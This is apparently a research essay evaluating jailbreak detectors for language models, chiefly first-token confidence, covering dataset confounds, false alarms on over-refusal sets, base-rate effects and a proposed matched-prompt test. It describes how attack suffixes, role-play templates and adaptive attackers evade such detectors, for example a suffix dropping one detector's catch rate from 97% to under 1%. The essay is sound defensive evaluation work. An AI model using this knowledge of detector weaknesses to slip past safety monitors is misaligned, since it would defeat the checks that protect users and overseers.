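The type of task may strongly affect the model's confidence. If a question needs a yes or no, the first token can be the answer itself, so confidence partly measures how hard the question is. The answer to an open request for advice can begin in many ways. In one Pure-Dove prompt, for example, someone whose wife has left asks what to do now. Replacing such prompts with easy yes-or-no questions would probably raise confidence on the benign prompts, and therefore the AUROC, even if the jailbreaks stayed the same.

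Shared templates also make the results look more certain than they are. If a template makes a model begin with "Sure", 500 prompts built from it are closer to one independent observation than to 500. Chen and colleagues repeated each measurement on random subsets of their test data, and the AUROC usually varied by less than 0.02. That range reflects the choice of prompts within their data, but not how much the AUROC would change with other templates or another benign collection.

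Topic alone can't explain their results. AutoDAN and AdvPrompter both start from the same kind of harmful request, and the benign prompts come from the same collections. Yet on Vicuna 13B, the AUROC of first-token confidence was 0.05 for one and 0.90 for the other, so the attack text must affect confidence. It's unknown whether it does so because it jailbreaks the model. The same text might have the same effect around a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe.

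Candogan and colleagues' detector, which uses the 50 largest probabilities at each position, has a similar problem. Their benign prompts include short questions about cooking a steak or the number of reptiles in the Amazon, while many of the jailbreaks are long role-play instructions. The 2,042 GCG prompts also share just 551 suffixes, and the 1,528 AutoDAN prompts share 619 opening passages. Because the researchers split the prompts at random, the same attack text could appear in both training and test data.

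### How easily a detector learns the wrong difference

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in probes trained on hidden states. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate, so separating these datasets required little understanding of harm. When the harmful prompts came from a new dataset, the probes often failed. One probe on Gemma 3 27B detected none of the requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench.

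The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as benign, so the probes had mostly learned to recognize the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets.

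*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) describes the same weakness in a detector that takes the model's replies as input. The detector relied mainly on the style of instructional writing, and one of its most heavily weighted features appeared to be an artifact of data processing.

First-token confidence is less likely to learn differences between datasets because its only fitted parameters are a temperature and a threshold, which can't memorise a dataset's vocabulary. But those differences can still raise its AUROC. If Llama 2 gives its top first token a higher probability on SuperGLUE questions than on long role-play prompts, harmful or not, the AUROC will be high even if harmfulness has no effect on the score.

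### Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones

The closest existing test is a control experiment in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, which measures the trend in a model's uncertainty as it reads a prompt. The researchers replaced their ordinary benign prompts with benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which are written to resemble harmful requests. One asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and another asks how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. The table gives the mean AUROC of monotonicity, the best feature on two of the three models:

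| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The paper concludes that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. It attributes the drop to overlap between the two groups. It argues that the result is a diagnostic rather than a failure, because most benign prompts in real use are routine.

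Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5. A value of 0.35 means the benign prompt got the more suspicious score in about two-thirds of the pairs. With harmful requests from StrongREJECT, the ranking was almost completely reversed, with an AUROC of 0.09 on Llama and 0.12 on Qwen3.

Wrong labels can't explain the reversal either. Some of the "benign" labels are debatable, such as the one on a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials. But mislabeled harmful prompts would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. I can't single out one cause, but phrasing or length could plausibly produce the reversal, since either might correlate positively with harm in one pair of datasets and negatively in another.

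The AUROC changed even with the choice between two ordinary benign sets. On Qwen3, it was 0.80 for StrongREJECT's requests against prompts from UltraChat and 0.98 against benign prompts from WildJailbreak.

This control is limited as evidence about first-token confidence because its harmful prompts were requests with no attack text around them, and its score was a trend over the prompt, not the probability of the first token. It shows how much an AUROC can depend on the benign set, but the AUROC of first-token confidence might depend on it less.

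A harmless question about poisons or explosives can lead a cautious model to split its probability between refusing and answering. If jailbreaks lower the maximum softmax probability because of this same conflict, such questions should be among the detector's most common false alarms.

### False alarms on over-refusal sets

Researchers use the safe prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, to measure how often a model or filter rejects harmless requests (over-refusal). No one seems to have published a false positive rate for first-token confidence alone on either set.

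Other methods often do much worse on such prompts than on ordinary ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. With two of the defences, the model refused less than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions on average, but its refusal rate on XSTest was 8 and 16 percentage points higher than without a defence. Wang and colleagues tested probes that flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

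Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, argues that OOD methods struggle with superficially benign prompts because these methods usually judge the prompt without the reply. Tint's detector uses both. First-token confidence uses only the start of the reply, so it captures little of the information the reply adds.

Detectors can also raise more false alarms on ordinary users' prompts than a test set suggests. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four detectors that read a model's internals and a fifth that uses perplexity. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction collection, and applied it to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of these, depending on the model. GradSafe, which Chen and colleagues used as a comparison, flagged between 8% and 30%.

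Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rates close to their targets, but the detectors then missed more jailbreaks. With a target of 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average across 12 kinds, although their mean AUROCs were as high as 0.96. For one attack on Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 0.2% of the jailbreaks at a target of 5%, because they scored above most benign prompts but just below the threshold.

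None of these detectors uses first-token confidence, but the same thing could happen to any score with a threshold. Pure-Dove is also heavily filtered.

### What the error rates mean when jailbreaks are rare

On Llama 2 7B, the full method of Chen and colleagues caught 93.3% of AutoDAN jailbreaks and flagged 12.9% of benign prompts. In a test with equal numbers of each, 88% of the flags would be right. Now suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak. Using the unrounded false positive rate of 12.85%, the share of flags that are right is

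(0.001 × 0.933) / (0.001 × 0.933 + 0.999 × 0.1285) ≈ 0.007

Out of a million prompts, the detector would catch 933 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and flag about 128,000 harmless prompts. That is about 138 false alarms for every jailbreak it catches. The result depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are:

| Share of prompts that are jailbreaks | Share of flags that are right | False alarms per jailbreak caught |
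| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 138 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 1,377 |

These are also some of the method's better error rates. On Vicuna 7B, it caught 67.7% of AutoDAN jailbreaks and flagged 22.6% of benign prompts. If one in every 1,000 prompts were a jailbreak, it would raise about 334 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught.

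A provider could choose a stricter threshold to reduce false positives. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the false positive rate on Llama 2 7B would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct, even if the detector still caught as many jailbreaks as before. It would almost certainly catch fewer, and the published error rates don't show how many fewer.

### When a cheap first filter is still useful

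Refusing every flagged prompt would block about one in eight harmless prompts. A provider could instead send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate classifier. At the rates for Llama 2 7B, that classifier would process only 13% of the traffic. Running Anthropic's first-generation classifiers on that share might add about 3% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for running them on every prompt. Anthropic's newer system, however, screens every prompt and adds only about 1%.

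The second classifier can't catch a jailbreak that the first filter misses. If it catches 95% of the jailbreaks it receives, the two together catch 89% of all jailbreaks. Their false positive rates can't simply be multiplied, because a harmless question about poisons may trigger both.

A first filter that takes little compute therefore makes most sense when a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal, and when something else screens the replies to unflagged prompts. It also has to flag a larger share of jailbreaks than of benign prompts. For AutoDAN on Vicuna 13B, first-token confidence alone flags most benign prompts and few jailbreaks, so sending prompts to the second classifier at random would work better.

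The full method fell to about chance level (AUROC 0.48 on Vicuna 7B) against attackers with full knowledge of the model and the detector. Chen and colleagues reply that it still detected attacks transferred from other models, with AUROCs of about 0.9.

### A fair test

A better experiment would put the same attack text around harmful and harmless requests, and also test every request without it. The possible causes of low confidence then predict different results:

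| What lowers confidence | Harmless request alone | Harmless request in attack text | Harmful request alone | Harmful request in attack text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attack text | High | Low | High | Low |
| The harmful topic | High | High | Low | Low |
| Conflict between refusing and complying | High | High | High | Low |

Chen and colleagues compared only the two outer columns, where all three causes would produce the same result. Rubenbauer and colleagues also tested plainly harmful requests and found that confidence over the first ten tokens fell little or not at all, which is evidence against topic being the main cause. But they didn't test harmless requests in attack text, so their results can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of a conflict.

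Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a collection along these lines in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite harmful and benign prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other. With the bare requests added, the collection has 6,269 prompts. But GPT-4.1 may have added its own style to the prompts it rewrote. Hand-written templates allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can insert different requests without changing any other words.

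If a detector flags a harmless request written with jailbreak text, whether that is a false alarm depends on the kind of text. Hardly anybody adds an unreadable suffix to a recipe request by accident, so a provider may not mind flagging it. But many people use chatbots to write fiction, so flagging role-play instructions is more likely to be a false alarm.

Matched prompts can also show how one part of an attack affects detection. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 850 harmful requests with and without an attack suffix. On Llama 3, MTK detected 97% of the prompts without the suffix but fewer than 1% of those with it.

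Refused and successful attempts need separate scores because a detector that catches only the attempts a model would have refused adds little protection. The predictions of the conflict explanation are also clearest for attempts near the boundary. Success needs to be judged carefully. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

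Researchers should set the threshold using only benign prompts. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold T is the confidence below which 1% of benign prompts fall. Researchers can't tell from benign prompts whether jailbreaks will have lower or higher confidence, so they have to decide which to flag before they see any jailbreaks. Alternatively, they can use two thresholds, which flag the 0.5% of benign prompts with the lowest confidence and the 0.5% with the highest. They should also leave the temperature at 1 or choose it without using jailbreaks.

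The benign prompts should include real users' prompts and difficult ones, such as those in XSTest, which *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used to set its detector's threshold. The set also has to be large, because showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

If any part of the detector is fitted to jailbreaks, it should be tested on types of attack not used in the fitting. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes such a test of a text classifier. The classifier was less likely to catch a type of attack the more that type differed from the others. Holding out whole types also keeps the same attack text from appearing in both training and test data.

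Such a test of first-token confidence would take little compute. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on similar topics. Combining each request with the 28 hand-written templates that Chen and colleagues used would give 5,600 prompts, in addition to the 200 requests without templates. The model needs to process each prompt only once to produce the score, but it would also have to generate full replies to show which jailbreaks succeeded.
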